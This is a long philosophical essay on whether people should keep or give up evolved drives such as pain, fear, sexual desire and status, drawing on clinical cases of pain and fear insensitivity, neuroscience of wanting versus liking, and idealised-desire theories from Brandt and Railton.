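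Humans have both fast, automatic systems and a slower analytic one. Stanovich calls the fast ones the autonomous set of systems, or TASS. They include reflexes, emotions and well-practised habits, and they respond whenever their triggers appear. The analytic system lets people imagine situations that are not real, and so consider what would happen if they had different goals. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, a later interview, Stanovich still holds that people need this ability to criticise their own desires and to pursue their own goals, not merely their genes'. He regards conflicts between first-order and second-order goals as part of the same struggle.

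According to a review in Metapsychology, Stanovich believes that TASS usually serves a person's interests by serving her genes' interests, but serves the genes when the two conflict. His examples do not fit this description very well. Prospect's review, *what drives the human*, discusses two of them: buying a chocolate bar against one's better judgement and having sex with contraception. If the chocolate makes the buyer unhealthy, it may be bad for his genes as well as for him. The craving is an adaptation to a time when sugar was scarce, and it now serves neither him nor his genes. Sex with contraception does work against the genes' interests, but it satisfies the automatic drive for sex, so the person need not override anything.

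A better example might be a young man's urge to fight a rival over an insult. If men who fought gained enough mates to outweigh the injuries, selection could have favoured the urge even though it shortened their lives. A man who wants a long, peaceful life would then have good reason to resist it. But the claim that selection did favour the urge is a claim about the past, of the kind Symons describes, and it needs evidence. Genes within one body can also have conflicting interests, as Spurrett notes, so there may be no single set of genetic interests to rebel against.

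Stanovich grants in the interview that the great majority of automatic responses are rational. They cause trouble mainly in what he calls hostile environments, where the usual cues mislead or other people arrange them for their own advantage. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the checkout may be an example.

### The argument from origin

This distinction between genes and persons suggests an argument about what evolution can tell someone about her drives:

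1. Natural selection explains why people have a certain drive.
2. An explanation of why someone has a drive is not in itself a reason for her to value the drive.
3. So the drive's importance in evolution does not in itself give her a reason to keep it.

To reach the conclusion, one must also assume that a drive's evolutionary importance is only its role in such an explanation. Mayr's view of selection supports this assumption. If somebody had designed hunger for a purpose, we could ask whether we owed it to the designer to keep it, but selection has no purposes and we cannot owe it anything.

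The same premises also support the conclusion that a drive's origin in evolution does not in itself give anyone a reason to discard it. Suppose a mother learns that selection favoured parental love because it helped to spread genes. She might be disturbed at first and wonder whether her love is real, but she has only learned how humans came to love their children. She still loves her child for the child's sake, not out of a secret concern for genes. Yudkowsky takes this view of our tastes for novelty and complexity, which lead many of us to find a life spent maximising fitness dull. He asks "So what?" of the fact that these tastes also came from evolution.

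If this is right, Stanovich's call to rebel cannot rest on the origin of our drives alone. He says we are right to recoil in horror when we learn that we exist because we were good at copying genes. But if a person's drives lead her to what she wants, their history gives her no reason to oppose them. She has a reason to resist the urge to fight because it threatens something she cares about, and she would have the same reason if the urge had come from her upbringing.

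Some philosophers would question the first premise. Elliott Sober has argued that selection explains the make-up of a population but not the traits of the individuals in it. He imagines a room that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can, since that depends on how the child learned. On this view, selection explains why the human population consists of people who feel hunger, but a particular woman's genes and development explain why she feels it. This weakens the connection between evolution and her, so it doesn't support the idea that evolution makes her hunger important.

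Selection also doesn't favour everything it produces. For example, people crave tobacco because nicotine acts on systems that evolved for other rewards, not because they evolved a drive to smoke. Selection therefore explains the craving only indirectly, but a smoker's reasons for keeping or losing it would be the same if selection had favoured it directly.

The second premise seems to conflict with some ordinary reactions. If a woman discovered that she craved a certain biscuit because the manufacturer had paid a hypnotist to make her want it, she might disown the craving immediately. The explanation seems to count against her desire, but it does so because she objects to being manipulated, or because she assumes the hypnotist served the manufacturer's interests and not hers. Someone who minded neither could learn the same fact and go on enjoying the biscuits. Muehlhauser and Helm rely on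 an attitude of this kind when they suggest that our desires should come from processes we approve of. A person might equally object to having desires that came from natural selection, because it is indifferent to her welfare. She would then have a reason to disown them, but that reason would depend on her objection as well as on the desires' history. If she applied it consistently, she would have to disown almost every drive she has.

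Under this argument, evolution can still serve as evidence. A hiker who is embarrassed by her fear of cliffs may learn that the fear probably spread because people without it fell. Cliffs are as dangerous now as they were then, so if she wants to live, she has a reason to keep some of the fear. A man who learns that his taste for sugar suits a world where sugar was scarce has a reason to trust it less in a supermarket. Knowing why a drive evolved helps people predict what it will do, and what they already want determines whether that is a reason to keep it. This knowledge plays the same role as the friend's knowledge of which box holds Fred's diamond.

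### Natural function and human good

Philosophers who base what is good for us on our nature also challenge the second premise. On one account of biological function, a heart is for pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped their owners reproduce, and a heart that fails to pump is defective. Lust might similarly be for reproduction, so there would be something wrong with a person who lacked it or kept it away from reproduction. But a failure of function in this sense need not be bad for anyone. The contraceptive pill interferes with the function of the ovaries by preventing ovulation, and a woman who takes it for that reason has nothing to regret. To show otherwise, one would need a reason why the function matters to her, beyond the fact that ovaries evolved to perform it.

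In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot argued that we judge living things by what members of their species need to live well in the way characteristic of them. An oak with shallow roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats from the kill without joining the hunt. She thought that vices such as cruelty are similarly defects in human beings. By a trait's function she meant the part it plays in the lives of a species' present members, and she explicitly distinguished this from an adaptation, which has to do with the species' history.

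Foot can therefore accept both premises. She can agree that the fact that selection favoured a drive is not in itself a reason to keep it, and still hold that some drives are good because of their part in human life. She did not think it is good for a person to choose everything that leads to reproduction. She regarded the inability to have children as a defect, but denied that choosing to be childless, or even celibate, must be one, since human good is different from the good of a plant or animal.

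Foot mainly disagrees with theories that define a person's good by what that person wants. Anthony, the sociopath from the first section, has no desire to help people but wants to have one. If he lost that second desire too, a theory based on his desires might imply that he lacks nothing. Foot would still say that he lacks something a human being needs. Whether she is right depends on how a standard for the species can give a reason to a member who doesn't care about it, and evolutionary biology cannot decide that.

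The political scientist Larry Arnhart gives evolution a larger role. In *Darwinian Natural Right* (1998), he identifies the good with the desirable and lists twenty desires he considers natural to humans and present in every society. They include parental care, sexual mating, friendship and social ranking, but also war. For Arnhart, evolution matters to ethics because it gave us the desires that make these things good for us.

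However, this makes the desires the source of value. If people had come to care for their children through a process other than selection, Arnhart would have the same grounds for calling parental care good. His list also describes what humans generally want, and is less informative about a person who lacks one of these desires or would like to be rid of it. Arnhart leaves much to prudence, the judgement people use to balance their desires in particular circumstances. Someone who wants peace more than the excitement of war can use that judgement against one of the twenty desires on his list.

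### What people share with selection

The conflict between fitness and human desires may be smaller than condoms and ice cream suggest. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight takes seven goals from a 2010 psychology paper that derives them from their connection with reproduction: physical needs, self-protection, friends and family, status, finding a mate, keeping a mate, and parenting. Dynomight scores how strongly people pursue each goal now compared with the evolutionary past, and the scores average 8.2 out of 10. Dynomight admits that the numbers are invented, but the examples behind them are real. People freeze their eggs, go through difficult fertility treatments and adopt children at great cost. Culture may explain part of this, since many parents raise their children to want children.

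But dynomight also argues that people who wanted to leave as many copies of their genes as possible would neglect friends, romance and careers, and donate sperm or eggs to as many people as they could. One Dutch sperm donor may have as many as 1,000 biological children, but few people envy him. People who want children usually want to know them and bring them up, and adoptive parents can do both without passing on their genes.

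A dispute on LessWrong concerns whether status is a stronger counterexample. It began with Eli Tyre's 2024 post, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, which was still attracting comments in January 2026. Tyre was responding to an analogy from AI safety, where researchers cite contraception as evidence that training may fail to give an AI the goal its designers intended. He pointed out that people recognise and pursue status in forms their ancestors did not have, such as a scientist's citation count, and that some plan for decades to get it. In a later comment, he called the post badly written and restated its main point. He had sometimes heard people claim or imply that evolution could not have given us a desire for fitness because it can only attach desires to things close to the senses, such as sweetness or smooth skin. Status is an abstract idea that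 no list of sights and sounds defines, yet people seem to want it, even on internet forums where they never see one another's faces.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the neuroscience of social drives, replied that a simpler reward could explain this. He suggests that the brain finds it rewarding when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, has good feelings about us. Learning could then extend the reward from in-person meetings to similar situations online. On his account, this works because our idea of another person's happiness overlaps with our idea of our own. Inclusive fitness has no such overlap, and a person could never observe her final total because her relatives go on having children after she dies. Another commenter objected that nobody has defined "status" precisely enough to test whether people aim at it, so we may just be calling whatever they turn out to pursue "status".

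If Tyre is right that selection can sometimes produce a desire for something abstract, the second step in Yudkowsky's explanation needs correcting. Status would still differ from fitness, since a person can gain a lot of it and have no children. People could also have the drive without endorsing it. In a post about these goals, Dynomight suspects that a desire for status or friendship motivated the post itself, and reports that knowing where the goals came from has had essentially no effect on pursuing them. Another writer might learn the same thing about himself and wish he cared less about his readers' admiration.

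## Pain, fear, sex and status as test cases

Whether someone should want to lose a drive depends partly on what else they would lose with it. A writer who wishes he cared less about his readers' admiration might change his mind if he got his wish and found that he had also stopped revising his drafts. For pain and fear, there is direct evidence of what else is lost, because a few people have a mutation or disease that leaves them with little or no pain, or little or no fear.

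A person may want to keep a drive instrumentally, as a tool, intrinsically, as an end, in both ways, or not at all. One way to tell is to imagine offering her a substitute. If she keeps her hunger only because it reminds her to eat, she would happily exchange it for a reliable phone alarm, but if she agrees with Watson that hunger is worth having, she would refuse.

### Pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain usually feel no pain from birth, although many can feel light touch. In one form, a mutation disables a channel that pain-sensing nerve cells use to send signals. According to *Post-operative analgesic regime in a patient with congenital indifference to pain*, the wider group of nerve disorders that includes this form probably has only a few hundred patients worldwide.

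*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a study of mutations in the gene for this channel, describes three girls aged 15, 5 and 3 with the same father. All three had scars from burns and cuts, had bitten off the tips of their tongues and had pulled out some of their own teeth. Broken bones and lost toes caused them little distress. Swelling revealed one patient's broken shoulder, and a limp revealed another's broken shin.

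*Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* reports similar injuries in five people with mutations in a different gene. All five had hurt themselves many times. Three had lost the tip of the tongue in childhood, and three had broken arms and legs. Four of the five had the same mutation, so they may be more alike than other patients are.

Such injuries accumulate and help shorten affected children's lives, according to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*. But Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in a case study also called *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, write that patients can live longer with careful medical attention. This attention partly substitutes for pain, because other people look for damage the patient cannot feel.

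Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, was 66 before doctors discovered that she felt almost no pain. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) report in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* that she came to their attention after a thumb operation that is normally very painful. She rated her pain afterwards at 0 out of 10 and needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. She had cut and burned herself without pain all her life, and often smelled her burning flesh before she noticed an injury. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow". She also scored 0 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

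Cameron has a common genetic variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also has a rare deletion close to the FAAH gene. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the average for four comparison subjects. Her son, who has only the deletion, is less sensitive to pain than most people but more sensitive than she is.

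She has fared much better than the three girls, perhaps because she feels some pain and her wounds heal quickly. But her hip had degenerated severely without hurting her, and surgeons replaced it the year before the thumb operation. She told the BBC in 2019 that it would be nice to have a warning when something was wrong. She wants the warning that pain provides, but she doesn't necessarily want to feel pain.

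Her case also can't show what a lack of pain does by itself. She has long had memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence, and the same genetic changes may have affected her memory as well as her mood and healing. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that the deletion reduces the activity of the FAAH gene and that the activity of many other genes in her cells is also altered. Someone who envies Cameron's cheerfulness may therefore be envying a separate effect of her genes rather than her lack of pain.

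### Replacing pain with another warning

In Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*, Yossarian asks why God could not have warned us of bodily dangers with a doorbell, or with neon tubes in our foreheads, instead of pain. Vacchablogga's *The evolution of pain* (2020) asks the same question about evolution. A doorbell would convey the information, but a creature that merely knew about an injury might do nothing about it, whereas pain also gives it a motive to act.

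Pleasure might replace pain as a motive. Vacchablogga imagines a creature that feels strong pleasure while its legs are healthy and mild pleasure when they are broken. If it can compare the two states, it has a reason to protect its legs. A simpler creature can't compare them, so mild pleasure gives it no reason to change anything. Pain would move it immediately, because being in pain is itself a motive to escape it. Even a creature able to compare might be satisfied with mild pleasure and not seek more.

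If this is right, adults need pain less than small children do, since they can think about consequences. The medical cases partly fit this. *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman who burned herself, broke bones and injured her tongue and corneas in childhood, but had little else in her medical history before she gave birth. Adults can learn to check a bath before getting in, but they cannot check inside their own hips for damage.

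The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build a substitute for pain for people who had lost feeling in their hands and feet to leprosy. In *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), he and Philip Yancey describe gloves and socks with sensors that set off a sound or a light when the pressure became dangerous. Patients often carried on despite the warnings. Brand's team then tried an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling, but patients switched the system off when they wanted to finish a job that would trigger it.

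These failures are relevant to a comment about Yudkowsky's essay *Serious Stories*, which is partly about whether a good life needs pain. The commenter thinks the main problem with pain is that it is "pushy and won't tune out". A sailor can learn to sleep in a ship's engine room, but a stubbed toe holds his attention. The commenter believes we could safely remove this feature, but the experience of Brand's patients suggests that we could not, at least while there is still an injury to prevent.

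Pain often continues when there is nothing left to do about it. A broken leg goes on hurting in its cast, and chronic pain can persist for years after an injury has healed. A better warning signal would be hard to ignore until the person had done what they could, and would then stop. It might also be less intense. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky points out that torture produces much more intensity than sex for the same effort, and wishes people could feel pleasures as intense and varied as their pains.

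Swenson argues in *Pain's Evils* that the pains that matter to us are more than painful sensations. They can include fear, a feeling of helplessness and what the pain means to the person who has it. A woman with chest pain might want to keep the sensation, which sends her to a doctor, but lose the dread that comes with it. If she would also give up the sensation once a scanner could warn her instead, she values it only as a means.

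Some people would give up pain even though it helps keep them alive. One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, who knows what pain is for, would rather feel no pain and die unexpectedly than suffer a lot of it to delay an inevitable death.

### Fear

S.M., an American woman, has felt almost no fear of things around her since adolescence. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition, damaged her amygdala, a region on each side of the brain. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. When she was 44, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, reported their attempts to frighten her.

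She had told researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. But when they took her to an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes, stroked its scales and touched its tongue. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept warning her that they were not safe, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. When the researchers asked why, she said she was overcome with "curiosity".

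At a haunted house, she led a group of strangers down the dark corridors, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters and scared one of them by poking him in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout. She also watched ten frightening film clips and reported little or no fear, though clips chosen to evoke other emotions made her feel disgusted, angry, sad or happy.

To track S.M.'s feelings in daily life, Feinstein and colleagues gave her a handheld computer that prompted her three times a day for three months to rate 50 emotion words. She answered 156 times. She consistently gave the lowest possible rating to only six words: afraid, nervous, scared, fearful, guilty and ashamed. "Fearless" had the highest average rating. The researchers didn't collect diaries from healthy people for comparison, but S.M. scored well below average on eight questionnaires about fear, which she completed several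 times over three years.

People have held S.M. up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She has trouble noticing threats and learning to avoid dangerous situations. Her condition can't explain all of these events, since she also lives in a poor, high-crime area, but Feinstein and colleagues think it very probably contributed to them. However, two psychologists who interviewed her without knowing about her condition thought her resilient and even "heroic". She felt upset and angry about the attacks but not afraid, and the researchers suggest that she may be immune to post-traumatic stress disorder.

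If S.M. really wants to avoid snakes, that desire had no visible effect in the shop. She may instead have accepted the common opinion that snakes are nasty, which would not be a desire. Either way, knowing that the snakes could bite did not stop her from touching them. Fear normally turns a belief about danger into caution, much as pain turns an injury into a reason to stop. Fear has the advantage that it can act before the injury.

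A later experiment showed that S.M. could still feel one kind of fear. S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage each took a single deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which can briefly make people feel they are suffocating. John Wemmie, the study's senior author, expected them not to panic, because in mice the amygdala detects carbon dioxide. All three panicked, compared with 3 of 12 healthy volunteers, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013). The three women gasped and tried to tear off their masks. Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"* reports that this was the first fear S.M. had felt since childhood.

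The difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance. Six of the 15 participants panicked, and if damage to the amygdala made no difference, the probability that those six would include all three patients would be:

(6/15) × (5/14) × (4/13) ≈ 0.04

The British Psychological Society notes that two of the patients were identical twins, so they were not independent cases and the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. The researchers think a healthy amygdala may normally inhibit panic. Many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts beat faster as they waited for the gas, but the patients felt no fear until they had breathed it in.

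Neuroscientists disagree about how to interpret cases like S.M.'s. Joseph LeDoux told Nature (in a report reprinted by Scientific American) that the amygdala contributes to our responses to threats, but that there is very little evidence that it generates the conscious experience of fear. The Martinos Center's *It's All in the Eyes* describes a paper by Lisa Feldman Barrett, who also thinks the amygdala's role is more complex than researchers first thought. For second-order desires, this disagreement matters less than the fact that S.M. lost one sort of fear and kept another. A person who would like to be fearless has to specify which fears she wants to lose. She may want to lose only her terror of public speaking and keep her fear of suffocating and of men with knives.

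Without fear, she might also find it harder to notice when other people are afraid. People with damage to the amygdala often struggle to recognise fear in other people's faces. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* finds similar deficits in people with psychopathy, who also feel less fear. This doesn't mean that losing fear makes someone a psychopath, and S.M. has never been convicted of a crime. But someone who wants to notice when her friends are frightened has another instrumental reason to keep her own fear.

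People can also want fear for its own sake. Many pay to see horror films, and climbers say they would enjoy an easy path less. S.M. enjoyed the haunted house without fear, as she enjoys rollercoasters, so excitement does not require fear. A horror fan could ask himself whether he would be content with the excitement alone. If so, he only tolerates the fear, but if he would feel cheated, being afraid is part of what he wants.

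### Sexual desire

Adults can live without sexual desire much more safely than without pain or fear. Even couples who want children don't strictly need it, because they can plan to have sex or use a clinic. People's reasons for keeping or losing sexual desire therefore vary much more than their reasons for keeping or losing pain or fear.

Some people would rather not have the sexual desires they have. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus recalls hearing someone ask the poet Sophocles whether he could still make love to a woman. Sophocles replied that he was glad to have escaped it, as if from a savage master. *Wanting to Want*, a LessWrong post, describes a man called Larry who is attracted to men and wishes he were not. Sophocles objected to how strongly his sex drive had controlled him, while Larry objects to being attracted to men.

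One commenter on that post thinks the mind has no separate second-order wants. On this view, Larry has a goal, such as avoiding disapproval, and his desire for men gets in its way, so he acquires the subgoal of losing the desire. His second-order desire would then be purely instrumental, and he should stop wishing to change if he moved to a city where nobody disapproved. Some men in his position do stop, but others go on wishing to change for years, and the commenter would have to find another goal to explain each of those cases.

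Other people want more sexual desire than they have, as Ryan does after his brain injury in Muehlhauser and Helm's example. If Ryan only wanted to please his wife, he could have sex with her without desire. But he probably wants to want her, and she may want that too. For such a couple, the drive is part of their marriage, and a substitute that produced the same behaviour would not give them what they want.

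Still others have little sexual desire and are content. Jan Shifren and colleagues surveyed more than 31,000 American women in 2008. About 39% reported low sexual desire, but only about 10% reported both low desire and distress about their sex lives. This is indirect evidence about second-order desires, because a distressed woman may want more desire or may only want less conflict with her husband. But most of the women with low desire probably did not regard it as a serious loss. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual requires significant distress before a doctor can diagnose low desire as a disorder, so if two women have equally weak desire and only one is distressed by it, only she can be diagnosed.

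### Wanting without liking

These people may have reasons other than pleasure for keeping or rejecting sexual desire. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, another LessWrong post, describes an imaginary machine that would give a person endless pleasure. Most people say they would not use it, because they also want to visit Costa Rica, have good sex and help the people they love. The post also cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain has separate systems for "wanting" and "liking", though they overlap a good deal, which is why we usually enjoy what we wanted.

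The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues separated liking from wanting in animals. To measure liking, they put a sweet or bitter liquid in a rat's mouth and filmed its face. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, as human babies do. To measure wanting, they observed how hard an animal worked for food, or whether it ate at all.

Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips normally when they tasted sugar. In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and others tested mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly and with fewer pauses than ordinary mice, but their faces showed no greater liking for it. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had earlier made rats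 eat eagerly by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus. During the stimulation, the rats did not react to sugar with more pleasure, and if anything they gaped more.

A rat's facial expressions are indirect evidence of what it feels, and Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means a pull, not necessarily conscious, towards rewards and the cues for them, rather than a considered desire such as wanting to finish a degree. But the experiments show that the strength of a pull and the pleasure of giving in to it can vary independently. Robinson and Berridge use this to explain addiction. They argue that repeated drug use makes the brain more sensitive to cues for the drug, so the craving can grow while the enjoyment stays the same or fades. Pleasure may therefore not be the reason Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug.

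*Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* gives everyday examples of the same pattern. Its author describes browsing Reddit for half an hour because the book he is really enjoying is in the next room and fetching it seems like too much effort. He also imagines someone who hates every second at a slot machine but keeps playing. How much he wants popcorn depends on whether he is in a cinema or at a used-car dealership. These examples lead him to doubt that he has "preferences" at all. A less drastic conclusion would be that people should not judge how much a drive matters to them by how strongly they feel it.

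Pleasure alone doesn't show whether a person wants to have a drive. A father who gets up at three in the morning to comfort his baby may not enjoy it at all, but he would be horrified by an offer to remove the love that gets him out of bed.

### Status

People rarely say they want status for its own sake, though many spend a lot of time pursuing it. Some deny having the drive or don't notice it, so it is hard to know how many have considered it and disowned it. But people who recognise it in themselves have several good reasons to wish it were weaker.

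One reason is that status is relative. In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's school of public health whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the first, giving up half their income to be ahead. If everyone works harder to get ahead, they may all end up more tired and in the same order. A lawyer could therefore want herself and all her colleagues to lose the drive for status, but not want to lose it alone, since she would then fall behind.

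Admiration also tends to be worth less to someone who knows she set out to win it. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith distinguished the desire for praise from the desire to deserve it. A violinist who wants to deserve applause will practise a difficult passage even if nobody in the audience could hear a mistake in it. If she discovers she cares mostly about the applause, she may be ashamed, and other people would admire her less if they knew. Her desire for status therefore gives her a reason to disown that desire, which may be why some people disown theirs.

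She can disown the drive and still act on it every day. Employers, publishers and possible partners respond to reputation, so she would need some status even if she did not love it. Cues such as a rival's prize or a new phone notification also trigger the drive. Like the gambler, she may check how many people have praised her latest recording, take little pleasure in the number, and check again an hour later.

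No known patient has lost only the desire for status, so there is no case like S.M.'s from which to estimate its value. Someone who stopped caring what anyone thought might be calmer, but she might also prepare less carefully and fail to notice that she was boring her friends. Caring about others' opinions helps people catch such faults, though it might work better to care a great deal about what a few honest people think and very little about what strangers think. Some people want to keep the drive as it is. A tennis player may love trying to be the best in the world and feel that her life would lose much of its point if she were content to come fiftieth.

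### Misjudging the loss

All these answers depend on people's opinions about lives they have not lived. Someone in pain notices every day how much the pain hurts, but seldom thinks of the injuries it prevents. S.M. may not know what she is missing, and Cameron did not know until her sixties that she was unusual. If people misjudge what they would lose by giving up a drive, their wish to be rid of it may be no more reliable than Fred's guess about box A.

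But people can also overestimate the loss. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* suggests that a life without suffering sounds unappealing partly because people fear change and lack imagination. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this kind of bias in 2006. Someone who thinks it would be bad to feel less pain should consider whether it would be good to feel more. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she should explain why the present amount is about right. Mutations that make the pain channel overactive cause syndromes of extreme pain, which nobody wants. She might answer that natural selection set the present amount, but it selected for fitness in environments without modern medicine.

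When someone keeps a drive as a tool, misjudging its usefulness is a factual mistake, and the clinical cases help to correct it. A man who thinks he would be better off without pain can read about Cameron's hip without having to imagine exactly what it is like to be her. He can then decide whether regular scans would protect his joints, and keep his ability to feel pain until they do. If the change were reversible, he could also try it for a week first.

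Facts of this kind are less useful when the drive is an end in itself. Someone who had never felt sexual desire could not learn from a list of its consequences what it is like to want a person. People who have lived both with and without a drive seem better placed to judge, and there are more of them than one might expect. Ryan, for example, remembers wanting his wife. The woman with congenital insensitivity to pain developed nerve pain after childbirth, and readily called it pain although she had never felt any before. But she knew only that kind of pain, not the brief, useful kind that makes people drop a hot pan.

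Losing a drive may also change how a person judges the loss. Sophocles was glad to be free of sexual desire, but he said so as an old man who no longer felt it, and at thirty he might have been appalled at the prospect. Neither reaction would prove whether he lost something valuable, because the drive itself might have caused the young man's horror, and the old man might have lost the ability to miss it. To find out, he would need a point of view from which he could appreciate both lives and which did not already favour either.

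## Philosophical theories that idealise desire

To judge whether losing a drive would be a loss, a person needs to understand life both with and without it. Several philosophers define a person's good by what they would want if they understood both. In an early version from the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option is better for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces later theories of this kind back to Mill's test. Henry Sidgwick thought the desires that matter are those a person would have with a "perfect forecast", emotional as well as intellectual, of what getting each thing would be like.

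Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, Michael Smith and David Lewis published influential modern versions between 1979 and 1994. Their theories have different implications for a man like Martin, who is married to Elena. She has never given him cause for suspicion, and he knows it. But when she is out late he feels a strong urge to check her phone, and he wants her to have no close male friends. He hates being jealous and would take a pill to stop. Some evolutionary psychologists think selection favoured jealousy in men because a man who unknowingly raised another man's child left fewer children of his own. Others doubt the evidence, but the example assumes that this explanation is correct and applies to Martin's jealousy.

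| Philosopher | Definition, applied to Martin | Role of second-order desire |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | A desire of Martin's is rational if it would survive vivid, repeated exposure to the facts, or result from it | It faces the same test as any other desire |
| Railton | Something is good for Martin if a fully informed version of him would want the actual Martin to want it or pursue it | The informed version has desires about Martin's desires |
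| Smith | Martin has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of him would want the actual Martin to do it | It may affect which desires the rational version keeps |
| Lewis | Something is a value for Martin if, with the fullest imaginative acquaintance, he would be disposed to want to want it | It is the attitude that makes something a value |

### Desires that survive the facts

Brandt called the exposure to facts "cognitive psychotherapy" in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person repeatedly calls relevant information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at a time when it can affect the desire. She may use any information available from the science and evidence of her day. Nobody may praise her, threaten her or sway her with evaluative language, so any change in her desires comes from the facts alone.

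Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast this with David Hume's view that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Brandt can criticise that preference only if it would fade when the person thought hard about what destroying the world involves.

Adrian Piper gives an example in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. A twenty-year-old has a strong desire to start smoking. She knows that at sixty she will be very afraid of dying from lung cancer, but sixty seems too far away to worry about. If facts and logic extinguish her desire to smoke, she will not start, and this may satisfy a desire she will have at sixty.

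Brandt relied on the psychology of learning, which treats many desires and aversions as associations. A boy who is afraid of all dogs because one bit him should become less afraid if he repeatedly thinks about the harmless ones. If Martin were jealous only because a former girlfriend had cheated on him, repeatedly thinking about how Elena differs from her might likewise make him less jealous.

An evolved drive may be harder to change. Someone standing on a glass floor high above a street can know that it will hold and still tremble. Martin's jealousy responds to cues, such as a late return or a stranger's name on a phone, and not to beliefs about who fathered whom. Even if he and Elena are past the age of having children and he knows exactly why men evolved to be jealous, he still wants to check the phone. If he goes through the whole of Brandt's procedure and his jealousy is as strong as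 before, it counts as rational on Brandt's theory.

Brandt accepts this result. In a passage Piper quotes, he writes that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". He wanted the test to depend on real psychology, so he distinguished desires that would actually fade from those that could conceivably fade. Piper objects that this is no distinction, because "would" already goes beyond what actually happens. But whether an undropped glass would break if someone dropped it depends on what the glass is like, not on what we can conceive. Brandt can say the same about whether Martin's jealousy would fade, though it is much harder to find out how a desire would respond to the facts than whether a glass would break.

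Martin's wish to be free of jealousy has to pass the test too, and it probably does. He then has two conflicting rational desires, and Brandt's definition doesn't give the wish special authority for being about the other desire. If the jealousy is stronger, it may even count for more.

The test can also remove desires that people are glad to have. Allan Gibbard suggests in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that he might lose his desire to dine in company if he vividly pictured his companions' digestive processes. Yet he would have learned nothing that made dining in company a worse way to spend an evening.

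Gibbard's example also raises the question of how a person should represent the facts. In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) argued that the same facts can affect people's desires differently depending on how they represent them. Martin could represent Elena's lunch with a colleague as an entry in her diary, or he could picture the two of them laughing. Both would be accurate, but the picture might leave him more jealous. Asking for the most vivid representation doesn't help much, because a photograph, a story and a metaphor are vivid in different ways.

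Brandt could require Martin to use every accurate representation, but the result might then depend on which one Martin used last. Brandt could also call a desire rational only if it would survive under all of them, and irrational only if it would survive under none. Many desires would survive under some but not others, and so have no definite status. That might be tolerable for a taste in ice cream, but it would leave Martin without an answer.

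### Advice from a better-informed self

Railton's theory does not require a desire to fade when the person learns the facts. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves a glass of milk, which reminds him of home. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his body and circumstances, would want him to drink clear liquids instead. Lonnie-Plus, who is not thirsty or ill himself, considers what he would want Lonnie to seek if he were about to be in Lonnie's position.

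A fully informed Martin-Plus would similarly consider what he wanted the actual Martin to want. If there were a safe pill for jealousy, he might want Martin to stop wanting Elena to have no male friends. Without one, he might want Martin to want counselling, or want to ask Elena to send a message when she was going to be late. These desires are about Martin's desires, but they belong to Martin-Plus and could differ from anything Martin now wishes about himself.

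Martin-Plus may still be jealous, however, because Railton creates him by giving Martin information and correcting his reasoning, and Martin's jealousy has already persisted despite the information. If so, Martin-Plus may want Martin to keep an eye on Elena. Asking him what he wants Martin to want therefore doesn't guarantee that Martin's own wish will prevail. That depends on which of Martin-Plus's motives is stronger when he imagines being Martin.

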